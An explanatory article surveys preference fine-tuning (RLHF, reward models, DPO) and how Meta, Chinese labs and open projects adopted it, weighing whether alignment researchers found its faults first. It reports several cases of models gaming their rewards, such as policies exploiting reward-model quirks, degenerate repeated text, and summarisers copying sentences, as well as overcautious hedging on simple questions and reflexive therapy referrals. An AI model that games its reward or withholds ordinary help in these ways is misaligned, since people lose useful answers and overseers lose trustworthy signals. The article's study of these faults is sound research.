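# Preference fine-tuning at Meta, Chinese labs and open-source projects: who found its faults, and why

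## Preference fine-tuning, its origins and the question of who would have found its faults

Preference fine-tuning means training a language model on judgements of which of two or more responses is better. It helps turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. Researchers who worried about keeping future AI systems under human control did much of the early work on it for language models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Meta, several Chinese companies and many open-source projects adopted the method for their own reasons and soon published accounts of what went wrong. Those accounts bear on a dispute over whether safety research taught the field anything about RLHF that it would not have learned anyway.

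### From text predictor to chat assistant

Developers first train a language model on a large part of the web to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This teaches the model to continue text, which is different from answering a person. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, a sensible continuation if the request came from a page of writing exercises. After fine-tuning, the same kind of model wrote the story.

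The fine-tuned model was InstructGPT, and its training method became standard. The method begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the imitation objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it pulls the model towards every human example, including the poor ones. Imitation also makes no use of people's ability to recognise good work that they could not produce themselves.

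The next step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

From these pairs the developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The number means nothing on its own. Only the gap between two responses matters, through the formula

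$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split among raters, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% will choose A, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that the contractors actually made come out as probable as possible. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the target is blurred from the start.

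Reinforcement learning comes last. The chat model, now called the "policy", writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) shifts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No human takes part in this loop, so it can run over far more responses than anyone could read, but nobody is there to object when the scores stop reflecting the quality of the responses.

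### The objective and the KL penalty

The quantity that this last stage tries to make as large as possible is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ averaged over prompts $x$ drawn from the collection $D$ and responses $y$ written by the policy $\pi$. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. A response that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference model did contributes a value of about 2.3 to that average. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence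 is penalized.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are still meaningful.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, rewarded a model for continuing passages from novels in a positive tone, using a classifier of product reviews in place of human raters. Without a KL penalty, one continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier evidently scored as very positive.

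Ziegler and colleagues also wrote down the policy that would be best under this objective:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model's probabilities and tilt them towards high reward. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy favours the higher-scoring response by about 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ it favours it by about 22,000 to 1. A small $\beta$ therefore amounts to a great deal of trust in the reward model. (Direct Preference Optimization, a later method that does without a separate reward model, starts from this same formula.)

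Developers disagreed about how much the penalty mattered. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set $\beta$ to 0.001 at Anthropic, an AI company. Their policies' divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". A finite training run also does not reach the theoretically optimal policy, so $\beta$ alone does not determine how far a model will drift.

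### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Learning from comparisons is older than chat models. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for turning scores into predicted choices, and by the early 2010s several groups were training small reinforcement learning systems on human rankings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), working at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled up this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, but a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make.

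Their reason, given in the introduction, was that hand-written reward functions often produce behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. They said this difficulty was behind recent worries, raised by Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others, about AI systems with the wrong objectives. They also found an early case of the problem in their own method. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

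Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make the model's prose more cheerful or more descriptive. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article.

Part of the method came from outside OpenAI. The KL penalty came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who worked on generating music and dialogue. Florian Böhm and colleagues were training a summariser on human ratings at the same time. This is some evidence that others would have developed the method itself without alignment researchers, though perhaps later. Ziegler and colleagues thought the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective".

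The 2020 summarisation project was the first convincing success with text. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, scored 43%. The team released its dataset of more than 64,000 comparisons and described the work as "motivated in part by longer-term concerns" about AI systems that do not do what people want.

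OpenAI's alignment team followed with InstructGPT in March 2022, using ordinary customer requests in place of Reddit posts. Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The full-size model's reinforcement learning stage took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Even a company with no interest in alignment could see from these two results that the method offered a better product for little extra money.

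Anthropic's version came a month later. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which gave the team a separate dataset on harm. The team retrained its models on new comparisons roughly every week. It published the helpfulness data and argued that "alignment data" should be a public good, kept separate from commercial data so that every developer could use it.

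On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and called it a sibling of InstructGPT. OpenAI said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* described the main difference, which was that trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

All five research papers in this line, from 2017 to April 2022, state an alignment motive, some more exclusively than others. Paul Christiano co-wrote four of them, as did Dario Amodei, who went on to lead Anthropic. Anyone can claim a good motive, and by 2022 OpenAI was selling access to the models that its alignment team improved. The early statements are easier to believe because there was no chatbot market in 2017.

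### Three motives and one question

The word "safety" covers at least two reasons for working on a chat model, and a third reason is unrelated to safety. Ouyang and colleagues mention all three.

An alignment motive is the wish to keep future, more capable AI systems under human control. Ouyang and colleagues showed this motive when they wrote that they were looking for "general and scalable methods that work for future AI systems", though they tested on the models available at the time.

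A product-safety motive concerns the product on sale now. GPT-3 made up facts and wrote biased or toxic text, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it especially important to stop this because customers were already using such models in hundreds of applications. A company can care a great deal about these faults without considering superhuman AI.

A commercial motive is the wish to make a product more useful, more popular or cheaper to build. In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to perform well on the company's own task, and distinguished this from their own aim of aligning general-purpose models.

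These motives can lead people to look for different faults. Commercial developers have reason to look for whatever drives customers away, and product-safety teams for whatever would embarrass the company or break the law. Someone motivated by alignment may also spend months on a fault that does little damage today. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, reasoned that an invented fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems will probably be harder to see and matter more.

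Safety researchers have argued about whether their work on RLHF was worth doing, and Christiano (2023) still defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. One possible benefit of that work is knowledge of how the method fails. If developers without safety motivations found the same failure modes by themselves, safety researchers added less of that knowledge than their defenders suppose. The defenders have a better case if those developers missed some of the faults or found them only with borrowed data, concepts and tests.

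In this question, "without safety motivations" means without an alignment motive. Meta and the large Chinese companies had ordinary product-safety reasons to stop their chatbots from giving harmful answers, but those reasons do not count as safety motivations here.

The label still fits some developers badly. A company funded by advertising can employ researchers who worry about controlling future systems, and the volunteers behind an open-source model may hold any mixture of views. It is safer to apply the label to a team's stated reasons for a particular piece of work than to all of a company's employees.

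Timing is another difficulty. By the end of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had published findings that a policy can exploit its reward model, that reward models favour longer text, that RLHF can lower benchmark scores, and that harmlessness training can make a model tell mildly unhappy users to seek therapy. A developer who reported one of these faults in 2023 may have come across it by chance, or may have looked for it after reading about it. How the developer noticed the fault is better evidence of which happened than what the fault is called.

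### How a fault comes to light

There are four main ways, and the work before 2023 already has an instance of each.

1. A training or benchmark number moves. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fall after RLHF. Mixing some of the original web-text training back in repaired most of the loss.
2. Staff read outputs. While using InstructGPT, the same team noticed that it hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.
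3. Users complain. OpenAI made ChatGPT free during its research preview partly in order to learn from users' feedback where it was weak.
4. Someone tests for a fault they had predicted. Stiennon and colleagues suspected that a policy could push its reward model past the point where the scores were any use, so they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had people judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher reward went with lower human preference.

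These routes require different amounts of prior thought. Any company that wants to sell something will respond to a falling benchmark score or an angry customer, whatever its staff believe about the future of AI. Reading outputs takes patience and some idea of what a good answer looks like. Testing for a predicted fault requires somebody to have thought of the fault already, and an alignment motive, or a paper by someone who had one, is most likely to have made the difference here.

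Real cases often mix the routes. Bai and colleagues found their models giving the same exaggerated replies to every sensitive question, then compared reward scores on harmful and harmless prompts to work out why. They also tested for a fault in advance by training a separate reward model on each half of their comparisons. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early on but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, which suggested that the policy was exploiting quirks of the reward model it was training against.

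Ratings can also improve for a bad reason. Raters preferred Ziegler and colleagues' model to human-written summaries of Reddit posts in 96% of comparisons. This worried the researchers, who found that the model was copying whole sentences 71% of the time. They concluded that raters were probably rewarding copies because copies are quick to check for accuracy. Their quality control had missed the problem during training.

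## How Meta, Chinese labs and open-source projects took up the method, and the reasons they gave

Open-source projects were the quickest to try the method after ChatGPT. By April 2023, volunteers for the OpenAssistant project had written well over 100,000 chat messages and given hundreds of thousands of ratings, and the company Hugging Face had published a worked example of RLHF on a Meta model. Meta's own RLHF model came out in July 2023, and most of the early Chinese reports followed between September 2023 and April 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had already described the method in detail, so these developers didn't have to invent it, but some of them doubted that it was worth the trouble.

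### Why Meta's team changed its mind

Meta let researchers and companies download Llama 2-Chat, in versions of up to 70 billion parameters, and published a long account of how it was trained. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) recalled that many of them had at first preferred supervised annotation because its signal is denser. A written answer corrects the model token by token, while a comparison shows only which of two whole responses someone preferred. Reinforcement learning was also known to be unstable, and it "seemed a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers.

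The team therefore began with examples. It tried public instruction data first, but found that much of it lacked the variety and quality that dialogue needs. Results improved notably when the team replaced millions of these examples with a much smaller set commissioned from vendors. It stopped collecting after 27,540 examples. Data from different vendors could still lead to models of markedly different quality.

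The team then compared 180 human-written responses with the SFT model's by hand. The model's were often just as good, so the team shifted its annotation effort from writing responses to comparing them.

Looking back, Touvron and colleagues made much the same case against pure imitation as Stiennon and colleagues had in 2020, though Meta's team seems to have needed to see the problem first-hand. They added that people vary less when choosing between two answers than when writing their own. They singled out low cost and speed as the advantages of reinforcement learning.

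An annotator wrote a prompt, read one response from each of two variants of the model, and had to choose between them. The annotator then marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta picked this simple pairwise comparison mainly because it allowed the widest range of prompts.

Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Those working on safety focused on prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses, and they also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. The team left out any case in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

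Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in this way, about 22 times as many as OpenAI's summarisation project had released in 2020. It added about 1.5 million from public datasets, including Anthropic's. Meta collected its own comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest models, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the model it scores starts writing differently. Anthropic had followed a similar weekly schedule the year before.

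As the data accumulated, the team trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to RLHF-V4 it used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the team fine-tunes the model on that response. After that, it followed rejection sampling with PPO. The team sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on its responses.

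The largest Llama 2-Chat roughly tied with ChatGPT. Human raters preferred Llama 2-Chat on 36% of prompts, called a tie on 31.5%, and preferred ChatGPT on the remaining 32.5%. The full set of about 4,000 prompts contained no coding or reasoning questions, and raters agreed with one another less when two models performed similarly, as these did. When GPT-4 judged responses to a different set of prompts, the latest Llama 2-Chat won more than 60% of the time.

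Touvron and colleagues also gave a public-spirited reason for the project. They said that products such as ChatGPT owed much of their usability and safety to fine-tuning on human preferences, but that this work was expensive and opaque, and that the secrecy was holding back the wider community's research on AI alignment. Meta did therefore cite alignment, as research that an open release would help other people pursue. Its reasons for choosing comparisons over more written examples were quality, money and time, which would also have applied to a company with no interest in future AI systems.

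### LIMA and the case for stopping early

Two months earlier, in May 2023, another group at Meta had argued in *LIMA* that most of this was unnecessary. Zhou, Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta's first Llama series on only 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote the other 250 themselves.

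They proposed that a model learns almost everything it knows during its first training on web text. Fine-tuning then only has to teach it which of the many styles it has learned is right for talking to users, and a small number of consistent, well-written examples should be enough. They called this the "superficial alignment hypothesis".

The results gave the idea some support. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. But the LIMA team conceded that its model was less robust than a commercial product. A company with millions of users will encounter many unlucky samples and hostile prompts, and the team said either could easily produce a weak response.

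Puxin Xu and Yuning Mao worked on both LIMA and Llama 2, and the two teams disagreed less than their methods suggest. Touvron and colleagues said their finding about small, clean SFT datasets was similar in spirit to LIMA's. The teams differed on whether training on preference comparisons adds much after that. The Llama 2 team had the better evidence, because it followed one model through every stage. On scores from Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety only after RLHF-V3. Those reward models may have favoured the model trained on them, so the team also used GPT-4 as a judge.

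### Meta after Llama 2: simpler methods, then less detail

A year later Meta still used comparisons but had dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a much larger model, with 405 billion parameters. Meta's Llama Team wanted a procedure that was easy to scale, and thought that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tended to be less stable. It chose SFT, rejection sampling and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. In the team's own trials, DPO needed less computation than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following.

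The work went through six rounds, each with new comparisons and new SFT data. After choosing the better response, annotators could now improve it, either by editing the text or by telling the model what to fix, which gave some prompts three ranked responses instead of two. The team discarded pairs that annotators had found hard to rank and asked for harder prompts as the model improved.

People were writing less and less of the fine-tuning data, and most of it now came from models. For each prompt, the latest model generated between 10 and 30 responses, and the reward model selected one to add to the SFT data. The team had to remove patterns common in the models' writing, such as too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies.

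The Llama 3 report lists 82% of the comparisons as general English, 7% as coding, 5% as multilingual, and 6% as reasoning and tool use, but it does not give the total. Nobody outside Meta can therefore tell whether the company's use of human judgements was still growing in 2024.

Meta gave a shorter account of Llama 4 than of its earlier models, in a blog post titled *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). It describes light SFT, followed by online reinforcement learning and then light DPO. Meta had found that too much SFT or DPO can restrict the model's exploration during reinforcement learning and make it worse at reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore removed more than half of the SFT data, which its own models had labelled easy, and 95% for the largest model. It used the final DPO stage to correct remaining problems with response quality. Meta gave no figures for preference data. An independent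 compilation with nearly the same title, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), later had to piece together the technical details from public material.

Meta then rebuilt its AI effort and, in April 2026, replaced Llama with the Muse family of models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and penalises long thinking. Meta said that more than 1,000 physicians helped prepare the health data, but it did not mention preference pairs or the people who rate responses. In *Life After Llama*, the education company DeepLearning.AI listed Muse Spark's training data and methods as undisclosed.

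Meta now publishes far more about how its models behave than about how it trains them. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) runs to more than 100 pages, with chapters on dangerous capabilities, resistance to attack, and behaviour such as sycophancy and scheming, but none on training. Outsiders can see the faults that remain in the finished model more easily than they could in 2023, but have a much harder time seeing those that appeared and disappeared during training.

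In August 2026 Meta returned to releasing open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, without going back to describing its training methods openly. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives one sentence to each training stage aimed at safety. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* describes the model as trained on Muse Spark's outputs and then fine-tuned with distillation and reinforcement learning.

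Meta has changed its policy on training models with data from its products and services. In 2023 Touvron and colleagues stressed that they had used no such data, but Muse Glimmer's training data includes information from Meta's products and services, according to its card.

Meta announced two more releases in October 2026. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark on 15 October. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave this version extra safety training because outsiders can modify it. Meta's newest models are Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it introduced for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta listed behaviours it had trained for, such as keeping private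 information private, and promised a fuller safety report.

### Chinese labs and the live product

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed early Chinese account of preference data. It describes how the team brought RLHF into production for ChatGLM, a free assistant already in service, in models of 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. ChatGLM was run by Zhipu AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now called Z.ai.

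Their reason for using comparisons was close to the one Meta's team had arrived at, that judging answers is easier than writing them. Good expert answers are expensive, and as the model improves it becomes harder to find people who can write better ones. The researchers could draw on earlier work for this reasoning, since they cited Llama 2 and the OpenAI and Anthropic papers.

Hou and colleagues started from prompts, whereas Meta had started from annotators. They gathered requests based on what people would use the product for, sorted them by intention, and made sure that each kind had enough examples. A classifier then checked whether each prompt was clear and made sense, and whether any model could answer it. It accepted a request for a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of under 5,000 but rejected one for tomorrow's winning lottery number.

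Annotators compared two responses to the same prompt and made a single choice based on both helpfulness and safety, which Meta had judged separately. Helpfulness included fluency, so a response that switched between Chinese and English counted as worse. Safety covered content that was harmful, toxic or likely to cause controversy. The team dropped ties and circular judgements, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

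This produced 221,866 comparisons, less than a sixth of Meta's number. The team tried both PPO and DPO, and on Chinese-language tasks the RLHF models won on average 15% more often than the SFT version. Training the 32-billion-parameter model with PPO took two to three days on at least 8 to 16 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. Unlike researchers at companies with a live product, few university groups could justify that expense.

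Other Chinese developers had published earlier and mostly revealed less. Baichuan, a start-up in Beijing, released Baichuan 2 in September 2023, trained with a reward model and PPO. Its team sorted prompts into more than 200 narrow categories to make them varied. The team trained the reward model only on responses from Baichuan's own models, because outside data had not made it more accurate. Meta's team had seen no harm from outside data and had kept it.

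Alibaba's first *Qwen Technical Report* came out in the same month. The Qwen team also used PPO, explaining that SFT alone tends to overfit and may limit a model's generalisation and creativity. Neither company published the number of its comparisons.

DeepSeek, a lab owned by a Chinese investment fund, went straight to DPO in *DeepSeek LLM*, published in January 2024. Its researchers built preference pairs for helpfulness and for harmlessness from their own chat models' responses. They found that DPO improved open-ended writing but barely changed standard benchmark scores.

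The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained the reward model for InternLM2, released in March 2024, on up to 2.4 million preference pairs. That is more than Meta collected itself, but fewer than the 2.9 million Meta used after adding public data. The Shanghai lab said it was concerned that people want conflicting things from a chatbot.

01.AI, the Chinese company founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, did not use preference fine-tuning at first. It released its Yi chat models in November 2023 and said in the accompanying notes that it had trained them only with SFT. Its March 2024 technical report describes a training set of fewer than 10,000 examples, all checked by the company's own engineers. This approach was close to LIMA's. 01.AI said the benefit was that the model's responses were more varied than those of other chat models, but warned that the same variety could make invented facts and inconsistent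 answers worse.

Chinese labs have since moved much of the work to verifiable rewards, which a rule computes by checking whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests. They still use human preferences where no such rule exists. For Qwen2.5, in December 2024, Alibaba used about 150,000 pairs for DPO and then ran online reinforcement learning. For Qwen3, in May 2025, it began with mathematics and code and ended with a general stage covering more than 20 kinds of task, some scored by a reward model trained on human preferences.

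DeepSeek used a preference reward model only near the end of training R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. In a fuller account published in *Nature* that September, the team reported 66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness. Another DeepSeek model, V3, judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order.

Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K2 in July 2025 and had the model rank its own responses against written criteria. MiniMax, in its M1 report of June 2025, started reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and gradually mixed in general requests whose answers a model had to judge. Zhipu's GLM-5 report of February 2026 describes a similar order, with reasoning first, then agent tasks, then general conversation. By then, these labs had become the standard of comparison for open models. When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026,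 it compared the model with Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and, on biology and chemistry, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### Open projects: volunteers, upvotes and GPT-4

People without a company's budget could not pay raters, so OpenAssistant asked the public. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reported that more than 13,500 volunteers had produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and more than 461,000 quality ratings. Volunteers could write as the user or the assistant, or rate and rank what others had written. The organisers wanted to make human feedback more accessible, because it was expensive and companies usually kept it to themselves.

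OpenAssistant's unpaid volunteers were a skewed group. Nine in ten of those who answered the project's survey were men, and their median age was 26. A company can ask its vendor for a different mix of raters, but a volunteer project has to work with whoever joins. It also depends on volunteers staying interested, and OpenAssistant stopped collecting data later in 2023.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, found judgements that people had already made. For *StackLLaMA*, in April 2023, its researchers used questions from the Stack Exchange websites and treated readers' votes as preferences. Each answer got the score

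$$s = \log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$$

rounded to the nearest whole number, with an extra point if the person who asked had accepted the answer. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scored 4, and an answer with 1 upvote that nobody had accepted scored 1, so the first became the chosen response and the second the rejected one. The researchers trained a reward model on 100,000 such pairs and then ran PPO on a small Llama model. They wrote the project up as a guide for others to follow.

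Votes are plentiful but only a rough guide to quality, since an early or funny answer can collect many of them. When Touvron and colleagues at Meta assembled public data for Llama 2's reward models, the biggest set was more than a million Stack Exchange pairs that Hugging Face researchers had put together for an open project months earlier.

The lasting replacement for paid raters was another model, and a measurement by Touvron and colleagues helps to explain why. When they asked GPT-4 which of two responses was more helpful, it agreed with Meta's annotators 58.6% of the time. Meta's own reward model, trained on more than a million comparisons, agreed 63.2% of the time. GPT-4 had no training for the task but still beat the other publicly available reward models the team tried. A small project could now get most of the benefit for the price of some calls to OpenAI's service.

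Cui and colleagues, a group centred on Tsinghua University, did this on a large scale in *UltraFeedback* (2023). They took about 64,000 prompts and collected four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then graded every response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique with an overall score.

Hugging Face built Zephyr on this dataset in October 2023. For each prompt, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues used the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO in a few hours. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while Meta's Llama 2-Chat, with ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86. The Zephyr team wanted to train a small model to serve its users well without any human annotation, and said that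 it had not addressed harmful output.

That comparison makes Zephyr look better than it is, because GPT-4 grades MT-Bench and also produced the judgements Zephyr was trained on. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own judgements.

The dataset also contained an error that the benchmark did not reveal. In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that made data-labelling software, sorted the chosen responses by score and began reading from the top. Some of the highest-rated responses were plainly bad. GPT-4's written critiques of them were harshly negative, yet their overall score was 10, the highest possible. Argilla found hundreds of these cases, in each of which models had been trained to prefer a response that GPT-4 had criticised. It traced them to a bug in the dataset and told both the UltraFeedback and Zephyr teams.

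Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of the four separate grades and trained its own version, called Notus, which scored about the same as Zephyr on the usual benchmarks. DPO had evidently tolerated some inverted labels, so nobody could have detected the bug from the scores. Argilla's staff found it by reading the data. They had no theory about the dangers of AI judges, but they did have a commercial interest in showing that data needs checking.

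The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, continued this approach and published nearly everything. It used UltraFeedback for Tulu 2 in November 2023 and for the chat version of OLMo, its fully open model, in February 2024. For *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues made new preference pairs from more than 270,000 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and some of the responses coming from the model in training. They finished training with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. They said they did this work because commercial labs' fine-tuning methods had pulled ahead of any that outsiders could study or repeat.

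For Olmo 3, in November 2025, Ai2 made preference pairs without having anyone compare the responses. It took the chosen response from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model, assuming that the large model's response would usually be better. The American non-profit was thus using a Chinese company's models to replace the kind of judgement that OpenAI had earlier paid about 40 contractors to make.

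### The three groups compared

| Model and date | Method after SFT | Preference data | Who or what judged | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, April 2023 | Trials of PPO | More than 461,000 ratings | Volunteers | Make feedback data public |
| StackLLaMA, April 2023 | PPO | 100,000 pairs for the reward model | Stack Exchange voters | Show others how to do it |
| Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | 1,418,091 comparisons, plus about 1.5 million public ones | Annotators | Better results for less time and money |
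| Baichuan 2, September 2023 | PPO | Total not published | Annotators | Better dialogue |
| Qwen, September 2023 | PPO | Total not published | Annotators | SFT alone overfits |
| Zephyr, October 2023 | DPO | About 64,000 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4 | A good small model without human raters |
| Yi, November 2023 | None | None | Nobody | A few carefully checked examples were enough |
| DeepSeek LLM, January 2024 | DPO | Total not published | Not stated in detail | Better open-ended writing |
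| InternLM2, March 2024 | PPO | Up to 2.4 million pairs | Not stated in detail | Reconcile conflicting preferences |
| ChatGLM, April 2024 | PPO and DPO | 221,866 comparisons | Annotators | Judging is easier than writing |
| Llama 3, July 2024 | Rejection sampling and DPO | Total not published | Annotators, who could also edit | Simple, stable and easy to scale |
| Tulu 3, November 2024 | DPO, then verifiable rewards | More than 270,000 pairs | Mainly GPT-4o | Give outsiders a method they can repeat |

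The totals are only loosely comparable. Meta's annotators compared conversations that averaged almost four turns, while Stack Exchange pairs are a by-product of people asking for help with problems such as programming bugs. A rating of a single message also provides different information from a choice between two messages.

Most of the reasons these developers gave concern quality, cost or access. Nearly all of them called their work "alignment", but the word had become broad enough to cover ordinary product improvement. Hou and colleagues used it to mean making responses more helpful, more accurate and safer, which any company with a chatbot would want. The word in a paper's title is therefore weak evidence that the team was thinking about how to control future AI systems.

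## Reward models: length bias, drift and reward hacking

PPO and rejection sampling use a reward model's score in place of human judgement. If the reward model makes a systematic error, training pushes the policy to exploit it, possibly without anyone noticing. Meta, the Chinese labs and university researchers working with open models reported three main problems: reward models scored longer responses higher, became less reliable as the policy changed, and gave high scores to responses that people did not want. The teams found these problems in different ways, and some had read about them before looking for them.

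### The loss and Meta's margin

Many of these developers trained their reward models with the loss that Ouyang and colleagues had used for InstructGPT, or a close variant of it. For each preference pair it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\sigma$ is Bradley and Terry's formula for turning a gap between scores into a predicted probability. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the rejected response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, so it corrects the reward model most strongly on the pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

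Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't keep the scores in any particular range. Hou and colleagues saw the scores of ChatGLM's reward model swing widely during training, and steadied them by adding the squares of both scores in each compared pair to the loss, which pulls them towards zero. The Shanghai AI Laboratory kept InternLM2's scores between −5 and 5 with a penalty that grows without limit near either end.

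Meta's annotators had recorded how much better the chosen response was, and the plain loss ignores that information. Touvron and colleagues made use of it by subtracting a margin $m$, which was larger when the annotator's preference was stronger:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

If the chosen response is again 1 point ahead and the annotator called it only negligibly better, $m$ is 0 and the loss stays at 0.31. Meta tried two sets of margins. If the annotator called the response significantly better, the smaller set subtracts 1 from the lead and the loss rises to 0.69, while the larger set subtracts 3 and the loss rises to 2.13. The reward model can then reduce the loss only by moving the two scores further apart.

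| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with no margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
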